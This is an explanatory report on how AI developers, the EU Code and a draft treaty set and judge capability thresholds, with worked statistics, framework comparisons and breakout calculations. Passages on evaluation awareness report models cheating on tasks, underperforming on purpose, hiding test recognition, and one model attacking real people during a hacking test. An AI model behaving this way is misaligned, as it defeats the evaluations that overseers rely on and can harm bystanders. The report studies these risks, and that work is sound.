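A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about nine points, on either side, so it runs from 21 to 39 percent and includes the alert level. A model with a true pass rate of 40 percent would still score below 35 on about one in eight such tests.

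More tasks would narrow the interval. With nine passes on 30 tasks, it would run from 14 to 46 percent, while with 323 tasks and the same pass rate, it would extend five percentage points on either side of that rate.

The interval covers only the chance error from the testers' choice of tasks. If a second team gives the same model better tools and raises its score ten points to 40, the score is past the alert level although the model hasn't changed. Adding tasks doesn't reduce the error from using weaker tools. Outsiders also can't tell from the score whether the first team lacked skill or preferred not to find more capability.

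The chance of success can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose one model has a 30 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and its user can recognise a correct result. Five independent attempts at a task raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If another model always passes the same 30 tasks and always fails the other 70, extra attempts add nothing. Both models would score about 30 percent on a single run, so testers have to repeat the tasks to tell them apart.

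### Alerts below the critical level

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next full assessment (CCL stands for critical capability level). In the simplest case, the alert should sit below the critical level by the amount of progress the company expects between tests:

alert = critical level − monthly progress × months between tests

If the critical level corresponds to a score of 50, models gain 2.5 points a month and the company tests every six months, models gain 15 points between tests, so the alert belongs at 35. If the rate of progress doubles, the company has to lower the alert to 20 or test every three months. The framework allows for either change when faster progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate. In practice, few dangers can be measured by a single score, and the company may also base an alert on expert opinion.

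When a model reaches an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually includes safeguards. The company may instead move the alert if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the alert is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the company that decides this also benefits from it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April 2026 update as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

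The framework's requirements for a model slightly below a critical level depend on the type of danger. The update added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model just short of the critical level for biological and similar weapons has probably reached the tracked level. The company must then assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before releasing the model widely, but it doesn't have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe. Hacking and manipulation have no tracked level. If the company concludes that a model is below every level, the model is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk".

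The framework does guard against gradual increases. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small gains add up, as separate steps do under the step-transaction doctrine. But a new assessment is necessary only if the company itself judges that the total gain is material and could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Tests can give little warning before a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Because nobody can observe that before Google DeepMind uses the model, the company plans to watch its own rate of progress as well as test scores.

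### Showing that an ability is absent

A rule can also put the burden of proof on the developer. One of Google DeepMind's tracked levels concerns models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level if, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

The burden of proof makes a large difference to a model near the line. In the example with 100 tasks and a line at 35 percent, these are the highest scores that would keep a model below it:

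| What the developer has to show | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|
| The score is below 35 | 34 |
| The whole 95 percent interval is below 35 | 26 |
| The interval is below 35 after adding ten points for weak elicitation | 17 |

The model that passed 30 tasks meets only the first of these standards. The stricter standards also give developers a reason to test carefully. With only 30 tasks, a model would have to score 20 percent or less to meet the second standard, because a smaller test has a wider interval.

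The drawback is that such a rule will also apply to models that lack the ability. As models improve, developers may have no test that can rule the ability out. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about ruling this out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now sets out capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

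### Warnings from component skills

A test of a complete task can give little warning when the task requires several skills at once, because most of the improvement in the separate skills takes place while the overall score is still low. Suppose a model has to succeed at all five steps of a task. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes the task in 0.5⁵, or 3 percent, of attempts. At 70 percent per step it completes 17 percent of attempts, and at 90 percent it completes 59 percent.

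Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, summarises two papers in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). The summary proposes measuring the "smaller preliminary components to high-impact capabilities", which it describes as "but for" skills because the model could not do the dangerous task without them. It also proposes arranging these skills in zones according to how close they bring a model to an unacceptable risk.

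A model just below the final threshold would already have passed through several zones. Apollo Research wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursory capability as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes would warn one another and could classify the most sensitive information. This would shorten the detection time in the breakout condition but would not slow the developer down. Apollo Research's second proposal might slow the developer, because it would make precursory capabilities trigger the commitments in companies' safety frameworks.

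However, a model with four of the five necessary skills may be a month or several years from gaining the fifth. A person or another program may also supply the missing skill, in which case the model doesn't need it. The zones are therefore more useful for telling when a developer should examine a model more closely than for estimating how soon it will reach the threshold.

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR, applies a similar idea to developers that trail the leaders. Under it, a developer starts with cheap preliminary tests and has "pre-hazard thresholds" as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

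### Tiers and margins in the EU Code

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, to comply with their duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached". It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

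The developer then applies a safety margin, which has to allow for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and possible safeguard failures. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50 and a model scores 38. The developer expects better tools to add five points after release, and scores on its earlier tests turned out to be eight points too low. Adding this 13-point margin brings the model to 51, so the developer should treat it as having reached the tier.

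The Code also applies to a model whose risks are acceptable today but will foreseeably "soon" become unacceptable. Before proceeding, the developer has to take measures to keep the risks acceptable, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or holding back the release. This is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, which normally requires no further measures if the model is found to be below every level. But the Code doesn't define "soon", and a developer could reasonably read it as three months or a year.

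The Code requires testers to match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools its ordinary users will have. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second exemption applies only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

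A developer might try to use that allowance repeatedly, with each model slightly more capable than the last. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model either completed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. A model that used the allowance therefore shouldn't become the reference for the next one.

The main weakness is that the Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". The developer chooses both the tiers and the margin and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. No single figure could suit every danger, but without any figure, an official has to argue with each developer about whether a margin of five points would have been enough.

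### What scores miss

Once the most capable models pass nearly all of a test, it no longer shows how much they differ. If two models score 97 and 99 out of 100, the second may be slightly better or much better. This saturation is a particular problem for developers who want to show that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do something harder, so a low score can be enough to rule the ability out. A high score doesn't show whether the model has the ability, so the testers need harder tasks, which take longer to write and mark.

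Models also sometimes pass a task by cheating, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the marking. A score that counts such passes overstates the ability the test was meant to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and gave the testers information about the model's hacking ability that a score of zero would leave out.

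Abilities added after release are harder to allow for. A test measures a model at one time with one set of tools, but customers may later connect the model to better software, let it work for longer or train it further. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate this by testing models with tools and extra computing time, but it acknowledges that others may work much harder to draw out dangerous abilities than it does in its tests.

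How a company releases a model also affects how wide the margin should be. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards if someone discovers a new way to improve it. Once a company publishes the parameters, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so its margin has to cover any improvements those people might make later.

### Models that suspect a test

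Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, came from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Elicitation also affected the scores, since using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered the measured ability by up to eight percentage points.

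Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model thinks about tests without a prompt. AISI has more recent evidence on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, which warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

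The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a large effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When a task that tempts models to cheat included a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53. This comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, reassuring results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

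Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its hacking test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

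These studies concern how models choose to behave. For capability thresholds, the main worry is that a model might deliberately underperform, leading a developer to conclude that it is below a threshold it has crossed. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 report found that models could do this when told to, but no evidence that they did it spontaneously. That evidence is a year old, and models have since become better at recognising tests. If underperformance is possible, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can deliberately fail a task it is able to do, whereas passing without cheating requires the ability.

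*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. The paper also found that six models distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal calculations, so a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

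Looking inside the model may help evaluators see how it behaves outside tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it. Outside evaluators can adjust a model's internal activity only if the developer gives them access to it. The EU Code tells developers to provide such access to evaluation teams where appropriate, which leaves room for disagreement about when that is.

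A developer could in principle widen its safety margin to allow for test awareness, but it would need to know how much awareness changes the results and in which direction. Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about either, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company's reviewers found internal signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behaviour tests, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer can't convert these frequencies into points to add to a score.

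## What AI companies do when a model nears a threshold

Once a company has a test score and a safety margin, someone still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-documented decisions.

### Three frameworks compared

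OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The other two companies have revised theirs more recently.

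| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a staff safety group | An internal governance body |
| Duties just below the line | Regular risk reports | No safeguards specific to the threshold | A risk assessment, for dangers with a lower "tracked" level |
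| Internal use | Counts if it poses significantly more risk than earlier models did | Counts for the most capable agents | Counts for large-scale use of some models |
| Who can change the line | The board, after consulting a trust | Company leaders | The company |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Describes its security measures as fully effective only if rivals adopt them |

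Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company. The board and the trust need to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers rivals' models already create. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes an internal body at Google DeepMind that reviews safety cases before a wide release.

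Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold needed the same safeguards as one just above it. The current policy has no such rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its released models and discusses whether they have crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development. Its 2026 update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups other than states, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

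Internal use matters because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than the models it has already analysed, but it could use the model for some time before making that determination. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's decision to cover misalignment in models it uses internally, but criticises the proposed safeguards as inadequate and vague about how much assurance they must give.

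One careless competitor could loosen the safety rules at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but has not promised to.

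### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draw up plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that scores up to 2.8 times as high would keep the risk acceptable, and that scores five times as high would add significant risk. The result was too close to those figures for the company to rule out the danger.

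Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That reasoning is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company applied it.

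OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for High. It treated the system as High anyway and added the corresponding safeguards.

Both companies had safeguards ready, so caution meant some extra work and some wrongly refused requests, and both products still went on sale. Caution is much more burdensome when nobody has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI came closer to that situation in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert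 assessments.

OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified the safeguards that level needs. If OpenAI had applied the reasoning it used for ChatGPT agent, failing to rule out that level would have been enough to trigger the halt. An Astra model is now publicly available, so any halt was brief.

### Close, but below

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case, identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the capability took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

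Anthropic nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It thus did much of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, without declaring that it had. This is better for the public than only a finding that the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic had made the promise model by model, and could drop it more easily than a duty in its policy.

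METR, the evaluation organisation, has reviewed several of these judgements. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) then reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One objection was that the overall argument ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

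### Restricting access instead of ability

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model had improved at finding them in practice.

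About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Ordinary customers could use most of Fable 5's capabilities, while Anthropic withheld the most dangerous ones request by request.

Nvidia stayed under the 2023 export limits by making the H20 a weaker chip. Anthropic instead built the full capability and controlled who could use it and for what. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who can get it to do so. Restricting access can therefore prevent some of the harm that restricting capability would, and it lets defenders use a model that criminals cannot.

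A customer who wants the withheld ability only has to get past a filter, which takes far less work than training a model. Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filtering that it had missed at the time, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Anyone who stole the model's parameters would not face the filter.

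### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Limits on customers don't address a danger that arises inside the company. If AI speeds up AI research, every other dangerous ability may arrive sooner, and the developer's own use of its models matters most to that risk.

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

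Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate would therefore produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling how much employees produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A staff survey suggested that Mythos had made employees about four times as productive. Neither number measures how fast the models improve. Redwood Research also questions the survey figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking exactly how the survey was worded and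 how long people spent answering.

METR tried to measure that directly. Over the eleven weeks ending on 29 October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

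The estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A threshold based only on released models would have captured less of the change.

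METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

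In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's November findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

### Observed or expected

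*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of its existing models.

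The word "expect" made that conclusion possible. METR's estimate for the index gives different answers under different wordings:

| Wording of the test | Result for 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
|---|---|
| The best estimate of the observed pace is at least 2 | Not met |
| The whole interval is at or above 2 | Not met |
| The company cannot rule out a pace of 2 | Met |
| The company observes or expects a pace of 2 | Met, on Anthropic's forecast |

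Forecasts matter because measurements of past progress lag behind the current pace. Suppose the pace rises steadily over a calendar year from 1.4 to 2.6 times the old rate. It passes 2 in the middle of the year, but the average over the previous twelve months does not reach 2 until the end of December. A company that waited for the yearly average to reach 2 would act six months late, when the pace was already 2.6.

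A forecast is also much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Anthropic used a forecast to declare a threshold met, so the secrecy gives little reason to suspect it of hiding a danger. But another company could use an equally private forecast to say its threshold was still far away.

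Google DeepMind's threshold is worded to count only acceleration that has already happened, not acceleration the company expects. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

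On that account, Google DeepMind had not reached its threshold, regardless of how much it expected AI to contribute later. The finding also depends on what the company says caused its progress. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements cover different periods and may both be true. But a company can easily stay below this kind of threshold if it can credit a good result to extra compute.

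OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a much larger change. A model reaches it by being a superhuman AI research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is well short of fivefold, so the same year of progress could cross another company's threshold while remaining well below OpenAI's.

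Anthropic's declaration has few fixed consequences. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its internal AI development, closer tests of its models' behaviour and better attacks on its safeguards, but it does not call for a pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as putting AI that builds AI at the core of the business plan, and concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

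Some of Anthropic's firmer promises may not apply yet. Its policy requires an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. But on 9 November, the day before the declaration, Anthropic said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Read literally, the two statements mean that the company has met the threshold without having a model that crosses it. Its promises to delay development in some situations also cover a model it "will imminently develop", so they may take effect sooner if its competitors' conduct meets the other conditions.

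### Moving the line

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. He would prefer that companies honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter.

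Anthropic's record gives a good deal of support to the first prediction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In October 2024 the company turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. The company also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold compute buffer before a threshold. Two weeks after its difficult decision on Opus 4.6, it changed the benchmark in its research threshold from an entry-level researcher to the company's entire research staff or a doubling of progress.

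OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework. The first version had a Critical threshold for a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the 2025 version no longer covered mass manipulation. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that the need for a wider response from society does not excuse OpenAI from acting. OpenAI's published ratings had not put any of its models above Medium for persuasion, so there is little sign that it removed the threshold to let a particular model through.

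The companies' best defence is that their early thresholds were badly specified. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not confidently predict how a model would perform with six times the compute. Keeping a rule that could not be applied would not have protected anyone. Anthropic also decided that models able to copy themselves at the level it had first described did not need the stronger safeguards.

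The research threshold has been particularly hard to define. The February 2026 wording could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster progress. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI brought it back to the old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

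The July change took effect on the 8th, a week before the date at which Anthropic assessed its models for the August report. Anthropic was changing its policy so often that this suspicious-looking timing proves little. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July, and a date picked at random in that period would fall about nine days, on average, from the nearest new version. The timing of the May 2025 change to the security standard is harder to attribute to chance, because Anthropic issued no other version between the end of March 2025 and February 2026.

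Several revisions made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added levels below its critical ones, and OpenAI brought internal agents into its framework. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

But a poorly specified threshold is a reason to redefine the threshold, not by itself a reason to change what follows from crossing it. Anthropic could have redefined its research threshold and kept the promise to pause. It presented the February 2026 rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and fix what had not, but its main reason for dropping the promise was competition. The company argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments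 "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument may be right, but it would apply equally to a perfectly specified threshold.

A company also has a much stronger reason to find its model just below a threshold if crossing it would force the company to stop. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, its policy called for more security work and more reporting. Under the 2023 policy, a company in the same position without adequate safeguards would have had to stop. Anthropic also had a separate legal reason to be candid, because it was about to sell shares and investors can sue a company that hides an important fact from them.

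## Bans and pauses on AI development: how fast could a party break out?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because its competitors would have kept going. A treaty could stop those competitors too. Unlike most existing compute laws, it would ban training above a threshold outright. A party that wanted the banned capability would then have the same reason as a state with an enrichment plant to stop just short of the threshold and prepare to cross it.

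### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and call the draft's numbers guesses.

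Each limit in the draft targets a different precursor:

| Limit | Precursor |
|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP | New models close to the leading ones of 2025 |
| Ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Powerful models that already exist |
| Inspection of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with approved techniques only | Mid-sized models, and new methods that developers could test on them |
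| Declaration and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Computing capacity |
| Tracking of new chips, with possible caps on production | Future computing capacity |
| Ban or controls on research into better training methods and chips | Knowledge that reduces the work required |

An H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect almost no hobbyists.

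The post-training limit exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can limit how much anyone improves them. The draft counts all further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a developer could not avoid the limit by resuming an old training run.

The draft is inconsistent about mid-sized training runs. Its text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while the notes beside it describe only a duty to report. The text would let either government stop a mid-sized run anywhere in the coalition, which other members might find hard to accept.

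Scher and colleagues clearly expect parties to look for gaps. Their draft's definition of dangerous activities is "not limited to the final step" and includes precursors. Parties cannot split up a cluster to get below 16 chips or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an accuser may have to prove what an enrichment plant is for.

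### From 29 days to five centuries

By the breakout condition, a line prevents a capability only if the final step takes longer than detection and response together. Suppose the feared capability needs 10^26 FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 chips, the time is

10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

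The table gives the same calculation for other clusters. Its last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a cluster of that size.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | Starting to get difficult |
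| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Likely to be challenging |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 in two years, not five. They assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and keep the chips busy half the time. Treaty drafters should probably assume the shorter time, since a party trying to break out would use the faster method. At that speed, 16 undeclared chips would also reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks. The cluster limit therefore protects much less against improving a downloaded model than against training a new one.

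A secret breakout looks slow on these numbers. A cluster small enough to hide would need years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and in that time satellite images, electricity records or an unhappy employee might reveal it. An open breakout is more worrying. A government could expel the inspectors from its largest declared data centre and start training the same day. Other governments would know immediately, but would have only about a month to respond.

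The formal procedure in the draft could use up a week or more of that month. An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself before the matter goes to an Executive Council. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so either of its first members, the United States and China, could block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

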